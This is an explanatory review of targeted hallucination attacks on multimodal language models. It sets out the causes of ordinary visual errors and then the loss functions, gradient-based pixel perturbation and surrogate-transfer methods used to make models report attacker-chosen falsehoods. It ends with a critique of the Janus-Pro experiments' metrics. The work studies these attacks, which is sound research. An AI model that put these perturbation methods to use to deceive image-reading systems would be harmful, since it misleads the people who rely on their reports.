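# Targeted hallucination in multimodal language models: how a chosen falsehood is induced, how it differs from ordinary error, and why it matters to users

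## Image-describing models, ordinary hallucination and chosen falsehoods

A multimodal language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and documents, and learn what is in pictures they cannot see. Researchers call a false statement that a model makes about an image a hallucination. A spontaneous hallucination is an error that nobody arranged. In a targeted hallucination, an attacker chooses the false statement in advance and causes the model to make it by altering the image, the text in the image or the model's training data.

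A model might describe a photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa as showing a cat. It may have misread a curled-up shape in poor light, or someone may have changed the pixel values, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model answer "cat". A reader cannot tell from the description alone which of the two happened.

### From picture to sentence

Most of these models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) describes them for LLaVA-1.5, a small open model used in much of the research. The vision encoder divides the image into regions and turns each region into a list of numbers. The projector, a small network, converts each list into a visual token, which has the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives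 the visual tokens and the user's question, and writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time.

At each step the language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, write the step as

y_t ~ softmax( logit_θ( y_t | v, x, y_<t ) )

where y_t is the next word, v the image, x the question, y_<t the answer so far and θ the model's weights. The image is only one of the things on which the next word depends. If the question and the words already written make "sofa" or "cat" very likely by themselves, the picture may add little.

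The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, a system trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. The developers trained the projector on 595,000 image-text pairs, then trained the model on 158,000 examples of instructions with good answers. So the visual tokens that cover a dog contain the kind of numbers associated with the word "dog", and the language model has learned to continue the text accordingly. The system never makes a list of objects that anyone could check against the image.

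### What counts as a hallucination

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is unsupported by the image or contradicts it. The definition excludes omissions and expressions of doubt such as "it looks like". The paper's annotators sorted errors into inventions, mischaracterisations, misread text and miscounts. An older, coarser scheme sorts them into false objects, attributes and relations. For the photograph of the dog, inventing a ball would be a false object, calling the brown dog black a false attribute, and placing it under the sofa a false relation. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues class calling the dog a cat as a mischaracterisation, but a simple count of objects would record it as a cat that is not in the picture.

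*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, explains two common measures of hallucination. CHAIR is the share of objects named in a caption that are not in the image, so a caption that names a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a non-existent ball scores one quarter. POPE tests a model with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a ball in the image?" The two measures can give different results for the same model. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 captions, then asked it about each object it had named, with the picture still in view. It answered no about 10% of the time. A good score on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's free descriptions are accurate.

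### Why models err unprompted

One cause of hallucination is the language prior, meaning the language model's expectations about text regardless of what the picture shows. Ren and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model produced the word "seven", as it also did with no picture at all. To measure the effect more widely, they compared the model's word probabilities with and without the image. The image made less difference when the model hallucinated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 0.46 for hallucinated answers and 1.20 for correct ones.

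Larger models depend on text too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others with questions about images, but supplied no images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed. The paper treats this as a distinct kind of failure, because there is no image to misdescribe, but it shows how much of a plausible visual answer can come from the question alone.

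A second cause of hallucination is that some objects usually occur together. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states could identify the objects in a picture with more than 95% accuracy. Yet the model's last layer gave higher scores to absent objects that often accompany the visible ones, such as a television or a laptop. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give POPE figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025. These imply that the model answered yes when asked about roughly 1% of absent objects picked at random, and about 5% of absent objects picked because they often occur with those in the picture.

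Zhou, Jia and colleagues (*ReactBench*, 2026) deliberately provoked the same error. They edited photographs to remove one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked about the missing part, sometimes in wording that assumed it was there. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 64.5% of these questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% correctly.

The third cause is weak visual features, meaning that the encoder's output does not capture what is in the image. *Watch Closely* (2025) reports that small objects are affected most. It adds that visual and language errors are often entangled, because one false word makes related false words more likely. Xu and colleagues tested the role of visual features by changing the encoder or its input. Average POPE accuracy fell from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2% when they blurred the input with noise, lowered the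 resolution or substituted a weaker encoder, and it rose to 86.4% with a stronger encoder. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) likewise finds, across three model families, that misleading visual signals explain errors about attributes such as colour and material better than language priors do.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. Ren and colleagues blame the language model, because CLIP's encoder, tested alone, correctly judged whether the object was present in 83% of the cases where LLaVA-1.5 was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The precision and recall reported with that figure (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that in roughly 82% of those cases the object was in the picture and LLaVA-1.5 had answered that it wasn't, so a test that always answered "present" would have scored almost as well. In the remaining cases, where LLaVA-1.5 had answered that an absent object was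 present, the encoder test was mostly wrong too, as Xu and colleagues would predict.

Answer length probably explains part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that short answers rely on vision and long descriptions on language, and Sun and colleagues found that errors in 16,000 captions from an earlier model were concentrated towards the end. Errors in newer models' captions are distributed somewhat differently. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), whose sample includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, finds that most incorrect sentences are the second to fourth in a caption, perhaps because the opening and closing sentences tend to be general remarks that are hard to get wrong.

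### How common the errors are now

The hallucination rate depends on what the model is asked. Zhou and colleagues note that the older tests no longer separate the best models. Newer tests use harder pictures or leading questions. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of questions about whether an object exists, 23.3% of those about attributes and 28.5% of those about relations. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 22.0%, 26.0% and 37.0%. Questions that span several pictures are harder still. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports accuracy of 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.1% for GPT-5, compared with an average of 36.1% over 29 models.

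Errors also vary with the subject of the picture. *HalDec-Bench* finds more errors in captions of illustrations and images containing text than in captions of buildings and scenery. In long captions, *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) finds that errors are mostly misread text for charts and software screens, false spatial relations for films and posters, and wrong colours and categories for nature photographs. Describing a dog as a cat is an error of the last kind.

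The newest models do much better on simple questions, though not evenly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Of the 18 models' wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. A language model classified the errors, and a second one, from another company, classified 72% as visual.

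More reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. It seems that a model cannot use reasoning to recover information that the encoder failed to pass on.

The 73%, however, is a share of errors and does not measure how often errors occur in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, but they too discarded those that models already handled well, which left 2,876. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of these within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of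 the counting questions. Both studies show that otherwise very capable models still make elementary visual mistakes, but neither measures how often a model mistakes a dog for a cat in a clear photograph. The POPE results suggest that plain inventions of that sort are already uncommon.

### When someone chooses the falsehood

An attacker can also make a model report a chosen falsehood. In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2025) induced what they call "targeted visual hallucinations" in Janus-Pro, an open multimodal model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their method starts with a source image and a target image, which shows what the attacker wants the model to report. A program adjusts the source's pixels until the vision encoder's output, averaged over the whole image, resembles its output for the target. In one example, the source showed two aeroplanes in the sky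 and the target showed a dog behind a glass door. When asked about the original source, the model answered that there was no dog, but after the alteration it answered that there was a dog at the bottom of the image, looking up towards the plane.

Five differences separate such a result from a spontaneous error, and some are sharper than others.

The clearest difference between ordinary and targeted hallucination is who determines the false content. When a model errs by itself, the false word comes from its training and the picture, so it may call a sleeping dog a cat, a fox or a cushion without anyone having chosen that word. In a targeted hallucination, the attacker chooses the word, and can pick one as unrelated to the picture as "piano", provided the method works for that target.

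Both ordinary and targeted hallucinations can recur, but targeted ones are easier to reproduce on demand. An ordinary error can be quite stable for a given picture. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the models' shortfall in consistency to questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest to questions that it failed only sometimes. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed. An attacker, however, can start from a new photograph and produce the same falsehood again, while someone observing ordinary errors has to look for pictures that happen to trigger them.

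Spontaneous errors also tend to fit the scene, as do the wheels under the skateboard and the seventh dwarf with the other six. In Kelly and colleagues' data, 40% of the failed cases were near misses, off by one or wrong in a single element. A chosen falsehood need not fit the scene, although the model may supply a setting for it. Islam and colleagues combined a source image of a cake shaped like a roast turkey with a target image of cows in a field, and Janus-Pro described "a group of cows on a plate", outdoors, with trees and grass. An answer that merges source and target into one coherent but false scene is called a semantic fusion. Plausibility is a poor guide for the reader, because a careful attacker will choose a believable falsehood, such as a cat on a sofa in place of a dog. Some attackers build on errors to which the model is already prone, which produces images that fall between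 ordinary hallucination and chosen falsehood.

Models that are more accurate on unaltered images make fewer spontaneous errors almost by definition, since accuracy counts exactly those errors, but accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance to targeted ones. Islam and colleagues found that the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, described unaltered images better than the 1-billion-parameter version but was also more easily misled. Their comparison can't support their suggestion that greater capacity may bring greater susceptibility, because they made the altered images for the larger model and only then tried them on the smaller one. It does show that describing images better didn't protect the larger model. Xu and colleagues provide firmer evidence that accuracy doesn't measure how easily a correct answer can be made wrong. They took images that a model had answered correctly and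 turned the answers into hallucinations with tightly limited pixel changes.

The last difference is that someone gains from a targeted hallucination. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose skin photographs that did not exist, melanoma was among the common answers. An error like that could frighten a patient and send a doctor on a useless search, but it benefits no one. Now suppose a landlord who forbids dogs has a model check tenants' photographs of their pets. A tenant with a dog gains if the model reports a cat, and the landlord, who sees only the report, is misled. Attackers will also concentrate on the pictures where a false answer benefits them, so an error rate averaged over ordinary photographs is a poor guide to the risk in those pictures.

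### Neighbouring attacks and basic terms

Two other kinds of attack use similar techniques. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. For the photograph of the dog, "cat", "rug" and "loaf of bread" would all count as successes. This makes the attack easier, but less useful to someone who needs the landlord to read "cat". Other attackers alter an image so that the model breaks its content rules, for instance by giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. The harm then comes from the forbidden content, and the model need not say anything false about the picture.

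Islam and colleagues distinguish between training-time attacks, which poison the data a model learns from, and test-time attacks, which alter the input to a finished model. In test-time attacks on pixels, the perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets a value of 120 move anywhere between 116 and 124, about 1.6% of the full range either way. Such a small change can be enough because many pixels change at once, each in the direction that helps the attack. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute those directions exactly. Commercial companies usually keep their weights hidden, but an attacker can try a transfer attack on their models. This means using openly available models, called surrogates, to alter the image, then showing it to the hidden model in the hope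 that the effect carries over. In Islam and colleagues' test, images made for the larger Janus-Pro model had only a slight effect on the smaller one, even though both belong to the same family.

The success rate is the share of altered images that count as successes, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the criterion for success. Islam and colleagues report hallucination rates of up to 98.0% on open-ended questions, as judged by a language model. They also used BLEU-4, a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how much wording Janus-Pro's answers about the altered images shared with the target text. For the larger model, that overlap rose by at most 0.11. An answer can count as a hallucination because it mentions something that is not in the source, even if it describes the target poorly.

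## Theory: why an attacker can choose what the model reports

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is stored as 150,528 numbers. A perturbation budget of 4/255 allows each number nine values, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph has more than 143,000 digits. An attacker who wants the model to call a dog a cat can't try them all, but a program with the model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

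### The attacker's problem

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, give the problem a general form. With v for the image, it is

δ* = argmin_δ L( v + δ, T ), where |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ v_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here δ is the list of changes to the image, one for each colour value. T is the attacker's target, which an untargeted attack doesn't have. L is the loss, a number that falls as the model's state on the altered image approaches the target. "Argmin" means the δ that makes L smallest. The condition on |δ_i| is the perturbation budget, and the other condition keeps every colour value within the range of a valid picture.

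An attacker with white-box access can lower L step by step. The attacker's program runs the altered image through the model and calculates how a slight increase in each colour value would change L. The list of these effects is the gradient. The program then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers L, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. The procedure usually finds a good δ, but it may not find the best one, and even the best one may not make the model report the target.

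The attack's effect depends largely on the choice of the loss L. An output-space loss measures how probable the attacker's chosen words are, while a representation-space loss measures how closely the vision encoder's output for the altered image resembles its output for another image.

### Aiming at a sentence

For an output-space attack, the target T is a sentence y* of K words or word fragments. Zhang and colleagues use the loss

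L_out = −(1/K) Σ_k log P( y*_k | y*_<k, v + δ, x )

P is the probability the model gives to the k-th word of the target sentence, given the question x, the altered image and the earlier words of the target. The program supplies those earlier words, even where the model would have written something else. The logarithm makes the loss zero when the model is certain to write the target, and very large when the target is improbable. If the target is the single word "cat", raising its probability from 1% to 90% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.1.

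Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, state the same aim as maximising the product of the word probabilities. This product can be small even when each word is likely. Ten words at 90% each give the whole sentence a probability of only 35%. This is one reason an exact sentence is a harder target than the single label of an image classifier, a simpler network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

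### Aiming at another picture

For a representation-space attack, T is a target image, such as a photograph of a cat on a sofa. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, developed the approach for image classifiers. They minimised

‖ φ(v + δ) − φ(v_tgt) ‖²

where φ(v) is the list of numbers that image v produces at a chosen layer of the network, v_tgt is the target image, and the expression as a whole adds up the squared differences between the two lists. No word or class label appears in it.

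Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to multimodal models, using CLIP and similar systems as surrogates. These systems summarise a whole image or caption in one list of numbers, called an embedding, so Zhao and colleagues could match the altered image to either a target sentence or a picture generated from that sentence. They tried the picture because such systems may ignore word order, which would make "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" nearly the same target.

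An embedding of the whole image says little about where things are, and the same is true of the averaged encoder output that Islam and colleagues matched in Janus-Pro. Zhang and colleagues instead match the two images region by region:

L_align = −(1/N) Σ_i cos( f_i(v + δ), f_i(v_tgt) )

Here f_i(v) is the i-th of the N visual tokens, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-VL, the main model tested, the language model receives four sequences of visual tokens, and the loss averages over all four.

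Matching every token also helps remove the source. As the token for the dog's head moves towards the token for the same region of the cat picture, it loses information about the dog. L_out rewards naming a cat but has no term for the source, so the model may still answer yes when asked whether there is a dog.

### One question or many

The question x appears in L_out, so the program computes its changes to the image for one particular question, such as "What is the main object in this image?" Those changes may raise the probability of "cat" after that question but have little effect after "Describe this image." *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that images altered for a single question transferred poorly to other questions.

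One remedy is to add up the loss over several questions, but Luo and colleagues gained little from using more than about ten. They did better by also altering the model's internal representation of each question to raise the loss, so that the image had to produce the target text even with an unfavourable version of the question. They removed these alterations before testing. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) attributes the weakness of the earlier attacks to how little they changed the target word's probability at the positions that the image and the question occupy. This was observed in attacks that carried over poorly, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

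L_align does not depend on the user's question. In models of this kind, the picture influences the answer only through the visual tokens. If the altered photograph produced the same tokens as the target image, the language model would receive the same input for any question, and each possible answer would have the same probability as it has for the target image. The model would describe the cat, answer that there is no dog, and guess the cat's age if asked.

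This conclusion is certain only for an exact match, which a tight budget rarely allows. Extending it to close matches requires assuming that small differences between tokens cause only small differences between answers. The experiments are consistent with that assumption. On Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues' token matching beat their output-space attack on every question except the one they had optimised that attack for. Still, they have no bound on how much an imperfect match can affect an answer. Imperfect matches may also cause semantic fusions, as when Qwen3-VL placed the target's tabby cat on the stone steps from the source photograph.

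### A toy calculation

The formulas don't explain why changes too small to notice should be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation based on the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = Σ_i w_i v_i

Suppose the score s determines the odds of "cat" against "dog", with a higher score favouring "cat". Changing the image by δ changes the score by Σ_i w_i δ_i. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight by ε and decreases every input with a negative weight by ε. Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is ε·m·n.

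For a 224 by 224 photograph, n is 150,528. If m is 0.001 and ε is 4/255, the score shifts by about 2.36. Each input contributes very little, but all the contributions have the same sign.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by the same ε, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is ε·m·√n, or about 0.006. The chosen change therefore produces a shift √150,528, or about 388, times as large as the typical shift from random noise of equal size.

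If s is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 2.36 multiplies the odds by 10.6. This raises the probability of "cat" from 10% to 54%, making it the more likely answer. A typical random shift would change that 10% to about 10.05% or 9.95%, depending on its direction.

The factor of 388 holds for any ε and any weight size, not just the assumed 0.001, as long as all the weights are equal in size. If they followed a bell curve instead, the factor would be about 310.

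The shift produced by random noise would have to be 39 standard deviations from its average to reach even a tenth of the chosen shift. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10^326. A search reaches the full shift in one step, because in this model the signs of the weights directly give the perturbation needed.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made much larger changes to images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the full pixel range, and an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on deliberately altered digits misclassified 17.9%. The network trained on random noise had evidently learned almost nothing about the harmful directions. *Visualizing Deep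 Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) likewise describes adversarial noise, which an attacker adds to mislead a network, as very unlikely to occur in natural images.

So grain from a camera sensor is very unlikely to make a model mistake a clearly recognised dog for a cat. When a model makes that mistake without an attacker, a more likely cause is one of those described earlier, such as the language prior.

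### Where the toy falls short

Real networks are not linear, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the explanation to hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this on small image classifiers, which consist of many linear pieces joined together. They calculated exactly which pieces lie on the straight line between an image and its altered version. The line crossed many pieces, but if the explanation were strictly correct, both images would lie on the same one. For a normally trained network on handwritten digits, the median density of pieces was 1.36 times that of a line in a random direction. Across all the images tested, the slopes along the line differed from the slope at the start by more than 250% on average.

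Sabour and colleagues reached a similar result for representation-space attacks. They solved the attacker's problem for a linear approximation of the network at the source image. When they tested the resulting images on the real network, the distance to the target never fell below 80% of its original value. The full search, which recalculates the gradient as it goes, reduced the distance to 50% or less for most of the layers they tried. These results are consistent with the idea that many small changes add up, but a formula like ε·m·n can't predict how large the effect on a real model will be.

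The toy example also has only one score, whereas a description involves many words, each with its own probability. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single change usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once, so making a model say "cat" and making it deny the dog are partly separate tasks. The toy example also can't be used to predict which targets are easy. Luo and colleagues found it harder to induce the reply "not sure" across many questions than the word "metaphor", although "not sure" is a far more natural answer to a question about a picture.

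Independent random changes to pixels are also a poor model of natural image degradation. Shadows, blur and compression change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects on the score may not cancel as those of random noise do. The factor of 388 compares an attacker's search with random noise, and the gap between a search and natural degradation such as poor lighting is probably smaller.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that multimodal models are more sensitive to changes in images than in text. Under several assumptions, they prove that the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer, is smaller for images than for text. The theorem covers only the first word of the answer. It applies to a smoothed version of the model, which averages its answers over random noise, and it treats changes to the text as replacements of words by synonyms. It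 also compares distances in pixel values with distances between word representations, although the two have no common unit. A small certified radius means that the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only under small changes. It doesn't prove that a slightly larger change would alter the answer, or that an attacker could choose the resulting word.

### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

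Representation-space attacks need an image that looks like the source but has the target's embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces to represent an image. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) argue in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* that such images exist because of how encoders are built. The CLIP-based encoder they studied reduces 150,528 input values to an embedding of 1,024 numbers, or 147 input values for each output.

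Close to any given image, they approximate the encoder f by

f(v + δ) ≈ f(v) + J δ

where J is a table of 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Each entry records how strongly one output responds to one input. By a basic result of linear algebra, a table of this shape leaves at least 149,504 independent directions in which the input can change while the approximated embedding stays the same. Very different pictures can therefore share nearly the same embedding. For the linear approximation, this much is proved.

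Whether a picture with the cat's embedding lies within 4/255 of the dog photograph depends on how quickly the embedding changes in the remaining directions, which has to be measured. Salman and colleagues found that the embedding changed about 100 times faster in the directions they found by search than in random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than in the directions that should have no effect. The factor of 100 is similar in kind to the toy example's 388, but it comes from a real encoder.

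Their search then made unnoticeable changes to photographs of cats so that the encoder's embeddings matched those of a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. A classifier built on the embeddings labelled the photographs accordingly. They also found that the embedding changed roughly in proportion to the distance along the path from an original to its altered version. This may be compatible with the tests of the linear explanation, despite the apparent conflict. An encoder can respond evenly along a path found by a search even if its slope at the starting point would not have identified that path.

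Sabour and colleagues had earlier found the same phenomenon in image classifiers. With 100 random pairs of source and target images and a budget of 10/255, 95% of the altered images received the target's class and none kept the source's. They generalised from many examples that one can make a network confuse "almost any image with any other chosen image", but they reported exceptions. The method didn't always work on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, and it often failed at one layer of a network further trained on a narrow set of pictures.

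The cause remains uncertain. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on networks with random weights. At two of the three layers they compared, they came almost as close to the targets as they had with trained networks. This suggests that the architecture itself may be partly responsible.

The attack probably does not work only because the input contains more numbers than the output. One layer in Sabour and colleagues' main network has 186,624 outputs for 154,587 inputs, so the counting argument does not apply to it, but the attack still cut the distance to the target by about a third at a budget of 10/255. At a later layer with 4,096 outputs, it cut the distance by 88%. The result at the larger layer matters for multimodal models because their visual tokens together can contain more numbers than the picture does.

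Sabour and colleagues also found that, by their measures, the network's internal representations of the altered images did not look abnormal. For 71% of the pairs in their main network, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours among natural images as the target. Images altered only to change the class label lacked this close fit. If the same is true of multimodal models, the language model may receive visual tokens that resemble those of an ordinary photograph of a cat, which would help explain why a targeted hallucination can be fluent and detailed.

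### Why an alteration may carry over to another encoder

An image altered with one encoder can also deceive a model that uses another, which the theory so far does not explain. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on similar data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the others'. To test this, they altered images of digits to fool one network, then showed them to a linear classifier and a strongly non-linear network. When the original network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the non-linear network, the figure was 54.3%. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%, so linearity seems to account for a good part of the agreement but probably not all of it.

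Those alterations were untargeted, and a chosen falsehood is harder to transfer from one network to another. Sabour and colleagues found that, on average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images altered for one network, but usually not as the target. Explaining why networks share weaknesses therefore does not yet explain why they would report the same falsehood.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a result about an idealised pair of networks. One network calculates internal numbers φ(v) and then the score w·φ(v). The other applies a reversible linear transformation to the internal numbers and compensates for it in the final step:

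w·φ(v) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(v))

The two scores are equal for every image, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks. But a change d made directly to the internal numbers shifts the score by w·d in the original network and by w·(Qd) in the other. These shifts are equal for every d only if Q leaves w unchanged. If Q is a random rotation of 1,024 numbers, the effect in the other network is typically about 2.5% of the original effect and is equally likely to be in the same or the opposite direction. The chance that it reaches even a fifth of the original is below three in a billion.

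Gupta and colleagues use the term "representation-space attacks" differently, to mean direct changes to a model's internal numbers. The attacks described above change only pixels and use the representation only in the loss. Yet Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, an image resembles a direct internal change because it enters as a set of continuous numbers alongside the text. They propose this to explain why earlier researchers had failed to transfer images designed to make models break their content rules. In their own tests, such images transferred only between models whose visual tokens had a similar geometry after the projector. Luo and colleagues' output-space attack also had a success rate near zero on models with a substantially different architecture.

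Matching a target image ought to be less fragile. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the hidden encoder's output is always Q⁻¹ times the surrogate's. If the altered photograph and the cat picture have the same embedding in the surrogate, multiplying both by Q⁻¹ leaves them equal, so they also match in the hidden encoder, whatever Q is. The two encoders therefore don't need to be aligned, but they do need to distinguish between images in the same way, which separately developed encoders do only in part.

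Attackers therefore try to find changes that work on several encoders at once. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, minimise a sum over M surrogates,

Σ_m D_m( f_m(v + δ), f_m(v_tgt) )

where D_m measures the mismatch between the altered image and the target in encoder m. They reason that an image fitted to a single encoder exploits that encoder's peculiarities, whereas an image fitted to several has to rely on features they share. Varying the brightness and colour balance during the search is meant to have a similar effect.

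This conjecture is plausible, but an experiment by Gupta and colleagues doesn't support it. They altered images using one to seven image classifiers, and the number made no clear difference to how well the alterations worked on other classifiers. Their classifiers all had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting points, so there may have been few peculiarities to average out. Jia and colleagues combine encoders of different kinds. Even if their images transfer better, the reason could be similar encoders rather than shared features across different ones. Many multimodal models contain CLIP or another publicly available encoder, and a commercial model may use a close relative of one of the surrogates. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart while the encoders of commercial models remain hidden.

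## Experiments with full access to the model

Researchers have measured how often an attacker who can read a model's weights succeeds, mostly on open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The reported success rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%. The studies use different models and attacks, but much of the variation comes from what each study counts as a success.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) altered photographs at a budget of 16/255 to try to make four open models produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address, and collected 6,615 pairs of answers to the original and altered versions. A simple comparison of wording showed that 66.4% of the answers had changed, but a check for content related to the chosen phrase found it in only 50 answers (0.756%), two of which contained the phrase itself.

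The 0.756% rate is a poor estimate of what a purpose-built attack could do, because this attack chains two earlier methods and the second step loses much of the chosen phrase. An AI model also judged which answers were related to the phrase. The paper says these judgements were checked against a "human labeller", but that labeller was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, counting every changed answer as a success would have given a rate almost 90 times as high as counting only answers with the attacker's content.

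### Janus-Pro and the 98% error rate

The choice of measure matters just as much in the Janus-Pro experiment by Islam and colleagues, who matched averaged encoder outputs. They used more than 600 pairs of images from COCO (everyday photographs), SVIT (which they describe as domain-specific) and a set of images generated with DALL·E 3.

For each pair, they asked a general question, such as "What do you see in the image?", one about something in the source, and one about something in the target. Each had an open version and a closed version, which usually called for a yes or no. A small language model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, marked the answers as hallucinated or not. The table gives the percentage marked as hallucinated before and after the alteration, at the gentler of the two settings they tried.

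| Images and question format | General question | Question about the source | Question about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, open | 1.0 → 98.0 | 5.0 → 93.0 | 10.0 → 97.5 |
| COCO, closed | 0.5 → 99.0 | 2.0 → 96.5 | 10.0 → 96.5 |
| DALL·E 3, open | 36.0 → 85.5 | 11.5 → 55.0 | 32.0 → 80.5 |
| DALL·E 3, closed | 39.5 → 92.0 | 6.0 → 66.5 | 4.0 → 94.5 |
| SVIT, open | 16.1 → 88.3 | 20.5 → 76.7 | 25.8 → 78.5 |
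| SVIT, closed | 14.3 → 90.2 | 15.2 → 87.5 | 23.2 → 88.4 |

The rise from 1% to 98% on general open questions about COCO photographs is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different rules. For an unaltered image, the judge was told to fail an answer only if it contradicted the reference answer or made an impossible claim, and to accept reasonable extra details. For an altered image, the judge was told to fail any answer that included any element of the target. A description that got the whole source right but added one object from the target therefore counted the same as a description of the target alone. If both pictures contained a table, a correct answer that mentioned it could fail. Islam and colleagues did not apply the stricter rule to the unaltered images, so their results don't show how much of the rise is due to the change of rule.

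Error rates were also high on some unaltered images. Janus-Pro failed 32% of the open questions about the target on the unaltered DALL·E 3 pictures. Leading wording is a likely cause, because an open question such as "What type of clouds are predominantly featured in the image?" assumes there are clouds. When Islam and colleagues asked closed versions of the target questions, the error rate on the same pictures was only 4%.

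The closed questions about the target are the best evidence that the attack worked as intended, because they test almost directly whether the model reports something from the target image. The failure rate on these questions rose from 4.0% to 94.5% on the DALL·E 3 pictures and from 10.0% to 96.5% on COCO. Even allowing for a lenient baseline and a small judge, the alteration very often made the model report something from the target.

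The alteration much less often replaced the source completely. On COCO, the larger model's answers originally had a BLEU-4 overlap of 0.43 with the source text and 0.07 with the target text. After the alteration, both figures were 0.17. If a complete replacement would have reversed the original figures, overlap with the source fell by about 70% of the possible amount, while overlap with the target rose by less than 30% of it. BLEU-4 is a crude measure of meaning, but the table also suggests that replacement was often incomplete. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, 45% of answers to open questions about the source still passed the stricter rule.

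Islam and colleagues set no perturbation budget and instead reported how similar the altered images were to the originals. Their figures imply that a typical colour value in a COCO photograph changed by about 6.5 levels out of 255 at the gentler setting and about 21 at the stronger one, both more than a budget of 4/255 allows.

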